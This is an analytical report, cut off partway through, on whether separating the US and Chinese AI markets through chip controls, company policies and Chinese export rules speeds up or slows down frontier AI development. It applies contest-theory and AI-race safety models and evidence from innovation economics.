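# Do Separate National AI Markets Speed Up or Slow Down the Race at the Frontier?

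## What separate national AI markets are, and how separate they are now

National AI markets are separate when each country buys most of its AI from its own or allied countries' firms because laws or company policies keep other foreign suppliers out. The United States and China are the main case. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are at the frontier, the highest level of general AI capability reached so far, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind. Since 2022 the two governments and several of the companies have put up barriers between the two markets. Chinese businesses cannot buy ChatGPT subscriptions through ordinary channels, and Chinese labs cannot buy Nvidia's best chips. Many other countries still buy from both sides.

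Labs often say they move fast because a rival would release first if they stopped to test a model more carefully. Separate national markets change who a lab's rivals are, but whether they also change its speed is disputed.

One answer is that separation makes competition somewhat less intense. If OpenAI cannot sell in China and Alibaba cannot sell its services in the United States, neither can take the other's customers by launching early. A lab behind a barrier keeps its customers even when a foreign model is better, so it can test for another month. It also has fewer customers to win, which lowers the amount worth spending to be first.

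The opposing view is that separation replaces one race with several. A barrier removes only foreign rivals, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still compete for the same American customers, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot for the same Chinese ones. Governments fear another country's lead even if its products aren't sold at home, and a government that cannot buy from abroad has more reason to pay for a national champion. The races would then run in parallel, under regulators with different ideas of what makes a model safe enough to release.

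### Terms

In this report, racing means developing capabilities faster, or with less safety work, than a developer would choose if it had no rival. For example, a lab is racing if it cuts its planned safety tests from eight weeks to three because a competitor has announced a launch date, but not if it ships early because its tests went well.

The commercial prize is the profit a lab expects from leading in the markets open to it, for instance from selling office subscriptions across the United States, Europe and India. The strategic prize is the military, political and prestige value that a government expects from its country leading, for instance from having a model that finds holes in an adversary's networks before the adversary can patch them. A ban on sales shrinks the commercial prize but not the strategic prize, since such a model is just as useful to an intelligence agency when nobody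 in the other country can subscribe to it.

Two kinds of restriction separate national AI markets, and public debate tends to call both "decoupling." A market barrier is a rule or company policy that stops a foreign firm from selling to customers in a country, which cuts the firm's revenue. China's network filters, for example, block ChatGPT. An input control stops a foreign firm from buying what it needs to compete, as when the United States forbids the sale of top AI chips to Chinese labs. This slows the firm's work directly, including work on products it will sell only at home.

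The table sets out the main restrictions between the two countries as they stood in early December 2026.

| Layer | Who blocks | Whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | US government | Chinese buyers | In force since October 2022; licenses for some chips |
| Rented computing abroad | US government | Chinese-owned customers of large data centers | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Advanced chips | Chinese government | US chipmakers | A policy of self-reliance; Chinese firms still use US chips |
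| Public AI services | Chinese government | Any provider without state approval | In force since August 2023 |
| Closed models | US labs | Customers in China; at Anthropic, majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere | Company policy, 2024 and 2025 |
| Open-weight models | US government | Chinese developers | No general ban; House committee chairs recommend limits |
| AI technology | Chinese government | Foreign buyers and licensees | Draft; registration compulsory since October 16, 2026 |

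### Chips

The two countries' AI markets are most separate in hardware, mainly because of American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, has widened its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The ban on the very best chips has never covered every useful chip, and Washington licenses some exports of the H200, an older but still capable Nvidia chip.

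For years the rules also covered physical shipments of chips but not rentals. A Chinese developer could not import the chips, but it could pay a data center in Malaysia to run them. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes one such supplier, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese firms from data centers across Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

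The rule that BIS issued in mid-November 2026 targets this arrangement. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipments, and credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," the bureau's measure of chip throughput, added up across data centers that work as one. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, far fewer than in the clusters that train frontier models. Ordinary business customers may well stay under the threshold,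 but anyone training a large model will exceed it. Data centers already above it have 90 days to get a license. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-owned buyers.

China's preference for domestic chips works as a partial market barrier against Nvidia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2, 2026, describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to speed up self-reliance. It estimates that in 2027 the United States would have about six times as much computing power as Chinese firms can get from all sources. Strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licenses, would raise that to twelve times. If the American total is about the same in both cases, roughly half of the computing power that Chinese firms would otherwise have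 in 2027 comes from American chips that they rent, smuggle or import under license. These are scenarios, and smuggling is hard to estimate, but they suggest that a lot of American computing power still reaches Chinese firms even though hardware is where the markets are most sharply split.

### Models

Both the Chinese and American sides keep American closed models out of the Chinese market. Since August 2023, anyone offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China has had to follow interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration issued with six other agencies. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator, and its outputs must uphold "core socialist values." The measures do not cover firms that use a model only internally. They do not explicitly exclude foreign providers, but in practice a foreign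 lab would have to accept political testing that it has little wish to undergo, and China's network filters already block the best-known American chatbots.

The American labs stay out of China by choice. OpenAI began cutting off access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and stopped serving any company more than half owned, directly or through subsidiaries, by firms headquartered in China or another country it does not serve. This applies wherever the company operates, so a Chinese group's office in Singapore lost access too. No export rule obliged either lab to do this. A January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have created an export classification for the weights (the trained parameters) of some advanced models, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule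 formally repeals most of it, including, as Morrison Foerster note, the classification for weights. On the American side, then, company policy closes China to US models, and a company can reverse its policy much faster than a government can reverse a law.

Traffic in the other direction is much freer. Chinese labs publish many of their best models as open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run them on their own machines. A seven-month investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found American firms from startups to the Fortune 500 adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and close to the frontier. The committees looked closely at Airbnb, the food delivery firm DoorDash, and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*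 (Smalley, 2026) reports that the main uses were customer assistance, coding and inventory. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen to run an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog summary that takes the figure from the committees' text.

The chairmen, both Republicans, compare the trend with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They want limits on Chinese models, which is a reason to read their evidence with caution. The committees describe their three cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive." The cases show that adoption happens and why, but not how common it is, and the committees concede that much of the use is hard to track.

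A commentary in Caixin Global argues from this contrast that hardware markets can split while models keep crossing borders, because a government can count chips and stop them at a port but cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. This seems right for models already published but is less convincing for future ones. Models keep crossing borders because Chinese labs choose to keep publishing them and Beijing allows it, and since October 2026 Beijing has been writing rules that would give it more say over publication.

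### China's draft controls on AI technology

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The notice, 商务部 (2026), lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Public comment closed on November 15. Until the final list takes effect, a rule already in force requires exporters to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let control of its owner pass to a foreign entity.

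The definition of an export is narrower than the headlines implied. A ministry spokesperson said in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) that installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's premises counts as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, website or programming interface does not. Open-source releases and deployment on a Chinese firm's own overseas cloud would get near-automatic approval, and technology already in the public domain is exempt.

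According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, a model falls under the ministries' restrictions if it used at least 10^26 floating-point operations of computing, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all meet the parameter threshold. The open versions of the first two are exempt because they have been published, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and therefore not exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, but DeepSeek has released it in full, so the rule would hardly affect it either.

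The same article traces the policy to Manus, an AI agent startup that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks of the announcement and prohibited the deal in April 2026. Manus called it off in August. In the terms above, this was an input control, since it stopped an American firm from buying technology and staff and did not restrict who may sell chatbots to whom.

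Beijing may still go further. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft is much less restrictive and leaves ordinary commercial routes abroad open.

### Alliances, and Europe between them

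Both governments have also tried to organize other countries. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of critical minerals, semiconductors and AI infrastructure. Its membership was due to reach 24 by June 2026, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relies on the Financial Times and Euronews for its facts. In November a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavor (PTI, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signers as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore,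 the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026. The organization's stated purpose is AI development and governance, and it seeks to attract poorer countries. It does not control any chips, but membership may still bring a trade benefit, because China's commerce ministry has promised members easier terms for some of the technology exports it is about to restrict.

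Neither grouping is a closed bloc. Kazakhstan has joined the Chinese organization and was due to join the American coalition. Washington told Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, in May that joining did not oblige it to choose between the two powers, but in August Singapore was told by letter to choose, according to the commentary in Caixin Global. In November, in the same week as the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department put Singapore on its list of five countries with a higher risk of diversion, so friendship with Washington evidently does not guarantee easy access to American chips.

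The European Union does not fit neatly into either camp. In June 2026 it proposed a package of laws, including a Cloud and AI Development Act, to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. The same month it signed the Pax Silica declaration, which the European Commission calls a political statement without legal force. France has attacked the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe." No EU member signed the November text. Europe supplies one irreplaceable part of the hardware layer, the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. But it is mostly a customer for AI models, and American and Chinese developers face much lower barriers there than in each other's home markets. Both can still compete for customers in Europe, as they can in India, Brazil and much of Southeast Asia.

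### How far usage really divides

Barriers are easier to list than their effects are to measure. The figures that exist each catch part of the picture.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each layer of the industry is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of suppliers' squared percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Usage of frontier models scores about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine firms of equal size. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000. Having so few suppliers to control in chipmaking partly explains why governments have had more success dividing the market for chips than the market for models. But the index ignores nationality, so nine equal American labs would score the same as nine equal labs split between the United States and China.

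Usage data from model-routing platforms, which let developers send requests to hundreds of models through one account, can be broken down by nationality. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah, Clark and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 100 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that passed through the largest of these platforms, OpenRouter. Chinese open-weight models had roughly 1 percent of weekly traffic in late 2024 and close to 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, averaging 13 percent over the year. By billing location, the United States accounted for about 47 percent of tokens, Singapore for 9 percent and China for 6 percent. These figures are a year old, the market changes by the month, and OpenRouter's customers are unusual in that they shop around and care about price. The data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, people who use ChatGPT on their phones, and Airbnb's use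 of Qwen, which runs on infrastructure outside the platform. Cheap models also attract bulk work, so their share of spending is likely to be smaller than their share of tokens.

Estimates by country point to a sharper divide. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute put DeepSeek's 2025 share at around 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia, but found it was low across North America and Western Europe. The Chinese figure looks too high as a share of all chatbot use, because ByteDance's Doubao had more monthly users there by that autumn. The estimates also track only DeepSeek's product under its own name, so a model that an American firm adapted from DeepSeek's weights and renamed would appear as an American product, if at all.

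None of these measures tracks revenue, which is lopsided in a different way. American labs earn almost nothing in China. Chinese labs have users in the United States, but Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer for the models they were running, according to Bot Mutiny. An open-weight model can take business from an American lab without earning its developer any money. That may change, because newer Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

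## How dividing a market changes the prize and the number of rivals

A market barrier shrinks a lab's commercial prize and removes some of its rivals, which affects its spending in opposite directions. Economists work out the combined effect with a model called a contest, in which several parties spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize and none of them gets the money back. The textbook *An Introduction to Contests* treats patent races as contests, and Corchón's *The theory of contests* adds lobbying, lawsuits and election campaigns.

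### The basic contest

In the simplest version, a lab's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. A lab that accounts for 30 of every 100 dollars wins with probability 30 percent. If the lab spends x, its rivals together spend Y, and the prize is V, the lab's expected profit is

V · x/(x + Y) − x

One more dollar raises the chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)², so the lab keeps adding dollars until V · Y/(x + Y)² has fallen to 1. With n equal labs, Y is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Substituting these gives

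spending per lab = (n − 1)V/n²

total spending = (n − 1)V/n

Each lab expects V/n of the prize and keeps V/n² after its own spending.

Two labs contesting a prize of 100 spend 25 each. Ten labs spend 9 each, because any one of them is unlikely to win, but together they spend 90. Corchón shows that in a much wider family of contests, including those where spending has diminishing returns, each contestant spends more when the prize is larger and less when there are more contestants.

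### Two closed markets

Suppose four equal labs, two American and two Chinese, compete for one world market worth 100. Each spends 18.75, so the four spend 75 in total, and each expects a profit of 6.25. Now a barrier splits the world into two closed markets worth 50 each, with two labs in each. Each lab spends 12.5, so the four spend 50 in total, and each expects a profit of 12.5. The barrier has cut total spending by a third and doubled each lab's expected profit, which gives the labs a reason to welcome it even though each has lost half its potential customers.

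A lab's spending would fall further, to 9.4, if it lost half the prize but still faced all three rivals. Removing two of those rivals raises its spending to 12.5, because each remaining lab then has an even chance of winning.

By the same formulas, if a barrier divides the world into k equal markets with n/k labs in each, every lab spends (n − k)V/n², and total spending is lower than in an open market by a fraction (k − 1)/(n − 1). Splitting the world in two cuts spending by a third with four labs but only a ninth with ten, because with ten labs each market still has five competitors.

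Unequal markets matter more for the frontier. If the American side of the barrier holds 70 of the 100, its two labs spend 17.5 each, almost as much as in the open market. Above 75, they would spend more. Today's separation is also incomplete, because both sides still compete in third countries. If each closed home market is worth 30, the shared third market is worth 40, and one model serves every market, each lab spends 15, with 7.5 for its home customers and 7.5 for the shared ones.

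### Adding a strategic prize

The analysis so far assumes that labs compete only for customers. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes one AI race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, which compete for the strategic prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the race between countries with a "winner's advantage" that depends partly on how quickly winning leads to military superiority.

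Let S be the value of this strategic prize, and suppose that all four labs contest it with the same research that wins them customers. Each lab's spending rises by 3S/16, or 0.1875S, whether or not the commercial market is open:

- One world market: 18.75 + 0.1875S per lab
- Two closed markets: 12.5 + 0.1875S per lab

The barrier still cuts each lab's spending by 6.25, but this becomes a smaller share of the lab's total. If S is 100, spending per lab falls from 37.5 to 31.25, a drop of a sixth instead of a third.

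The barrier may raise S, because a government cut off from foreign models has more reason to back its own labs and may see the other side's barrier as hostile. An increase of about 33 in S, a third of the world's commercial prize, adds 6.25 per lab and cancels the saving. With ten labs, an increase of about 11 would be enough to cancel it.

This calculation assumes that the winning lab gets the whole strategic prize, for example as one large defense contract. Governments may instead split the money among their national labs. If each American lab gets half of S when either of them wins, a lab's spending helps its home rival win S as much as it helps itself, and the strategic prize adds only S/16 to each lab's spending. The barrier would then have to raise S by 100 to cancel the saving. Winner-take-all contracts therefore speed up the labs more than the same amount split equally.

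### Entrants and the fixed cost of training

A closed market can also attract new firms, since a mediocre model may sell well when customers cannot get a better foreign one. If each closed market ends up with five labs, each lab spends 8. Total spending across both markets is then 80, more than in the open world market with four labs, but each lab spends less than half as much as it would there.

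| Case | Labs | Spending per lab | Total spending | Left per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One world market | 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| Two closed markets, two labs each | 4 | 12.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Closed home markets of 30, shared market of 40 | 4 | 15 | 60 | 10 |
| Two closed markets, five labs each | 10 | 8 | 80 | 2 |
| One world market, ten labs | 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

The last column shows whether entry is plausible, because a lab has to cover its fixed costs out of what it has left. Training a frontier model costs about the same whether the model will serve one country or the whole world. Corchón derives the number of contestants by assuming that firms enter until what each has left equals what it could earn elsewhere. With a fixed cost F, the same condition means that entry stops when V/n² equals F, so n is the square root of V/F.

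With a fixed cost of 6.25, the world market supports exactly four labs. A market half that size supports two, because a third would reduce what each has left before the fixed cost to 5.6. The smaller market could support five labs only if the fixed cost were 2 or less. At 6.25, each of the five would lose 4.25, which a state that wants five national labs would have to cover. So protection draws in many entrants only where training is cheap or the state pays for it. Open weights and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) cut costs for followers but help much less if a lab wants to pass the frontier.

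Dividing a market also duplicates fixed costs. Ignoring rounding to whole labs, halving a market cuts the number of labs it can support by about 30 percent, so two half-sized markets together support about 40 percent more labs than one whole market. Under free entry, the labs' spending plus their fixed costs uses up the whole prize whether or not the market is divided. Division therefore saves nothing overall and puts more of the money into parallel training runs from which each side learns much the same things.

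Market size also limits how much a lab can spend on a training run and recover through sales. If a run costs 60, a lab could recover the cost by winning a market worth 100, but not one worth 50. If the cost of each new generation of models grows faster than revenue, labs in divided markets will reach this limit sooner than labs in a single market. A government could raise the limit by paying the missing 10, and would do so if it valued the lead enough. It is hard to tell how close any real lab is to the limit, because labs mostly keep their training costs and revenues private.

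### Total spending and the speed of the best lab

Ten labs spending 8 each could move the frontier faster or slower than four spending 18.75, depending on whether labs learn from each other. If each lab builds only on its own work, the frontier moves at the pace of the best lab, and the divided world, with ten labs, is slower. If labs learn from each other through publications, open weights and people changing jobs, total spending is a better guide to its pace, and the divided world is slightly faster.

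Luck also matters, because more labs make more independent attempts and only one has to succeed for the frontier to advance. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani tested this on 9,661 TopCoder competitions, in which programmers wrote algorithms for 645 set problems. The same problem often went to groups of different sizes. Adding competitors lowered scores at every level, as contest theory predicts, but the top score fell less than the rest. On problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, where nobody could tell in advance which approach would work, the extra attempts outweighed the drop in each competitor's effort and the best result improved. Frontier AI research seems closer to these uncertain problems than to routine ones, but AI labs, unlike the programmers, have to raise billions of dollars for each attempt.

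The strongest competitors also react differently from the rest when they face more rivals. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, covers 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests with random assignment. Most contestants did worse when the organizers added rivals, but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* offers an explanation. With more entrants, a top contestant can expect the best rival score to be higher, so winning takes more effort. If labs behave the same way, the entry of protected labs would slow the weaker labs in a market and might speed up its leader.

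The effect of the barrier also depends on whether the labs are equally efficient. Suppose the two American labs get one unit of progress per dollar, while the two Chinese labs, short of advanced chips, need $1.50 per unit. In one world market, Corchón's formula for unequal contestants gives 24 units of progress per American lab and 6 per Chinese lab. If the market is split into equal halves, each American lab falls to 12.5 and each Chinese lab rises to 8.3. The American labs lose half their customers and gain little from the absence of the Chinese labs, which were weak rivals. The Chinese labs no longer face stronger rivals. With an unequal split that leaves the American labs 75 of the 100, each American lab falls only to 18.75, and each Chinese lab also falls, to 4.2.

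### When speed costs safety

In these contests, going faster costs labs only money. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds the risk of a catastrophe at any one lab that destroys the value of all of them. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. Faster capability research leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous stage.

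Labs also compete for a commercial prize, and finishing first improves a lab's odds of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning it over a rival by the same factor. In Gan's calibration, a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5.

The central quantity is the hurdle, the cut in cumulative hazard (roughly, the added-up risk of catastrophe) that one more month of delay must bring before a lab will accept it. A high hurdle means a lab that is hard to slow down. For N equal labs it is

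Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

The rate r, 0.25 percent a month in the calibration, is what a lab loses by getting its money later. Gan multiplies it by N because each lab causes only one Nth of the industry's hazard and ignores the harm its speed does to the others. κ, set at 7.5 percent a month, measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and N − 1 is the number of rivals it can take the prize from. Π is the prize and B is the value each lab keeps whoever wins, so Π/(Π + NB) is the share of the industry's total value that the contest decides. Gan sets Π at three times B.

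For three labs, the discount rate contributes 0.25 percent a month, the harm to the others that each lab ignores contributes 0.5, and the contest contributes 7.5, for a total of about 8.3 percent. A common rule that bound every lab and maximized their joint value would need only 0.25 percent a month.

| | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing for research, percent | Takeoff, months | Chance of catastrophe, percent |
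|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three labs | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four labs | 10.6 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

Adding labs makes each one race harder here, whereas in the basic contest it makes each one spend less. The hurdle rises with the number of labs almost entirely because of the assumption that a newcomer splits a fixed total hazard into smaller pieces, so that each lab feels responsible for less of it. Dividing each hurdle by the number of labs gives what a lab gains privately by finishing a month earlier, which hardly changes, at about 2.5, 2.8 and 2.7 percent a month for two, three and four labs.

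Gan also considers a variant in which every lab that trains its own frontier model adds a fixed amount of hazard. In this variant, the hurdle is about 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four, so research shares can fall as labs are added. Total risk still rises from one lab to five in Gan's calibrated cases, because there are more places for something to go wrong. This variant looks closer to the case of protected national champions, since a new frontier lab in Shanghai adds danger without making the labs in California safer.

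With three labs and the same κ, cutting the prize to a third lowers the research share from 50 to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Tripling the prize raises the research share to its 95 percent ceiling.

These figures all describe a scenario. Gan took the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would put half their computing into research, which makes the 50 percent an input. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead, the three-lab hurdle drops from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. Removing the contest then closes 20 to 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 39 to 91 percent when the chance is 75 percent. The share depends on whether the contest is removed before or after the labs' disregard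 for each other's losses. If the chance is below about 12 percent, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race.

Gan lists further limits of the model. Labs cannot change their research share along the way or react to a rival's visible lead. Safety effort is fixed, income from customers during the takeoff doesn't count, and computing power grows at the same rate whatever the labs earn. That last assumption removes the link between a smaller market and a smaller research budget, which the fixed-cost argument depends on.

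### Safety work and the number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work), and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads each firm to put a larger share into speed, which raises both the industry's total speed and the chance of disaster once AGI arrives. A firm in a crowded industry can still be slower than one in a concentrated industry because it has fewer resources.

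The model also has a critical "market size," which seems to refer to the number of firms rather than customers. Above that size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. In an industry with few firms, it can also make AGI safer because the firms have enough for both speed and safety work, but in a crowded industry it adds to the danger. The two kinds of restriction that separate national markets therefore have different effects. A market barrier that lets many subsidized labs enter pushes an industry toward the crowded case. An input control, such as a chip ban, takes resources from the labs it targets, which should delay them, but if they are few it may also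 lead them to cut safety work first.

### Carrying the models across a border

Gan models a single domestic industry and covers restraint between countries in a separate paper, so applying the hurdle to a divided world is an inference. Treating a barrier as a cut in the number of labs from four to two lowers the hurdle from 10.6 to 5.0, but this exaggerates the effect because it assumes that a catastrophe in the other country does no damage at home.

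A better adaptation separates the number of commercial rivals from the number of labs creating danger. It has four labs, each responsible for a quarter of the hazard, but each competes commercially with only one other. The hurdle becomes 4 × [r + κ/2 × Π/(Π + 2B)]. If the barrier halves the prize and leaves B unchanged, the hurdle falls from 10.6 to 7.4, and the research share drops from 95 percent to between 11 and 50 percent. If the barrier also halves B, because a company with half the market is worth half as much even when it loses the race, the hurdle is 10.0 and the labs hardly slow down.

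Market size doesn't matter in that case because a catastrophe would destroy a smaller company as completely as a larger one. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) get the same result from a model of two firms, which they suggest may also describe countries. A firm keeps advancing as long as the percentage gain in its profits from slightly better technology exceeds the rate at which disaster strikes. Halving all profits leaves that percentage unchanged, so the firms stop at the same point.

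Removing the rival altogether can reduce how far a firm goes, but only to the point where a monopolist would stop. Two competing firms never stop earlier than that, and if each sees immediately when the other stops, they never go further than a firm would if its rival stood still. If they learn of a stop late, they can go further, and if the news is very slow, they may never stop. Separate markets could make this worse if they leave each side knowing less about the other's labs.

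Whether a smaller prize slows a lab therefore depends on what holds it back now. A lab that cannot raise money for a larger training run will slow down when it loses half its customers, but a lab that has the money and hesitates only because of the danger may not slow down, because it has less to gain from speed and also less to lose in a disaster.

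## What happens to innovation when foreign rivals are shut out

The contest models count a lab's rivals but largely leave out how far ahead or behind those rivals are, which matters a great deal in other industries. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter argued that competition discourages innovation because it reduces the profits that reward it. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a firm with comfortable profits and little competition may see no reason to innovate. Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends on whether a firm is level with its rivals or behind them.

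### Escaping a rival and giving up on one

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) put the two effects into one model in *Competition and Innovation*. Two firms make the same product, and each innovation cuts a firm's costs by one step. A leader can never be more than one step ahead, because when it advances again its rival automatically copies its previous technology. The leader earns a profit p and the laggard earns nothing. When the firms are level, they either undercut each other until neither earns anything or collude and split p between them. The model measures competition by how little they collude, on a scale d from 0.5 (full collusion) to 1 (none).

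Two level firms that compete hard earn almost nothing, so either one gains nearly all of p by getting a step ahead. More competition therefore makes them do more research, which Aghion and colleagues call the escape-competition effect. A laggard also earns nothing, but if it catches up it only becomes level, and being level is worth little when level firms compete hard. More competition makes it do less. If the laggard's chance of copying the leader without any research is h per period, and future profits count as much as present ones, the research rates are

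level firm: n = √(h² + 2dp) − h

laggard: √(h² + n² + 2p) − h − n

With p at 16 percent of industry sales and h at 0.2, these give:

| Competition between level firms | Research by each level firm | Research by a laggard | Share of time the firms are level | Innovations in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 45% | 0.443 |
| Fairly strong (d = 0.81) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 33% | 0.462 |
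| Full (d = 1) | 0.40 | 0.12 | 29% | 0.458 |

As competition increases, innovation across the industry rises and then falls, in an inverted U. It falls because, under strong competition, level firms soon pull apart and discouraged laggards catch up slowly, so the industry spends more of its time with one firm behind. Total innovation hardly changes in this example, but level firms do 62 percent more research under full competition than under none, and laggards do 40 percent less.

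Aghion and colleagues looked for the inverted U among 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They counted each industry's patents, weighting them by how often later patents cited them, and measured competition by the average profit margin. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5 percent, close to the median industry. The fitted curve implies about 36 percent fewer weighted patents at a margin of 10 percent and about 31 percent fewer at 1 percent. The curve kept its shape when they used only changes in competition caused by privatizations, merger rulings and the European single market, which makes it less likely that innovation was driving the margins. It was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close. When they used research spending instead of patents, the shape was similar but not statistically significant, since few British firms had to report that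 spending before 1990.

### When foreign firms enter

Margins don't show whether a rival is foreign. *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2008) comes closer to the case of a market barrier because it studies foreign firms that opened new plants in Britain. It follows 5,161 British-owned establishments in 180 industries from 1987 to 1993. For each industry, it measures the share of workers in newly opened foreign plants and how far British output per worker lagged behind that of the same US industry.

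A typical increase in foreign entry, half a percentage point of employment, added 2 percentage points to annual productivity growth at existing British establishments in industries near the American level. It added 0.7 points in the median industry and reduced growth by 0.6 points in industries far behind. Average growth was about 1 percent, so these effects are large. Patents at 174 listed firms followed the same pattern, which suggests that the firms were innovating and not just copying the newcomers. The explanation is again that firms near the frontier can survive a strong entrant by innovating, while firms far behind expect to lose whatever they do.

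If closing a market has the opposite effect of opening one, these results imply that shutting out foreign leaders slows domestic firms close to them and slightly helps those far behind. The study covers only reforms that opened markets, so it doesn't test this assumption. A firm that has already learned from foreign competitors may not return to its old habits when they leave.

### Two studies of Chinese imports

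China's growth as an exporter gave economists a much bigger test, and the two leading studies disagree.

*Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) matched more than 170,000 US patents to 6,081 listed firms and compared industries by how much Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2007. Because American demand could drive both imports and patents, the study isolated the part of import growth that also appeared in eight other rich countries. For each percentage point that Chinese imports gained in an industry's US market, its firms' patents fell by about 1.4 percent, their research spending by just under 1 percent and their worldwide sales by 0.8 percent. Estimates based on two changes in trade policy were similar. Patenting by universities and government bodies in the same technologies did not fall in this way, so a lack of new ideas in those fields does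 not explain the drop.

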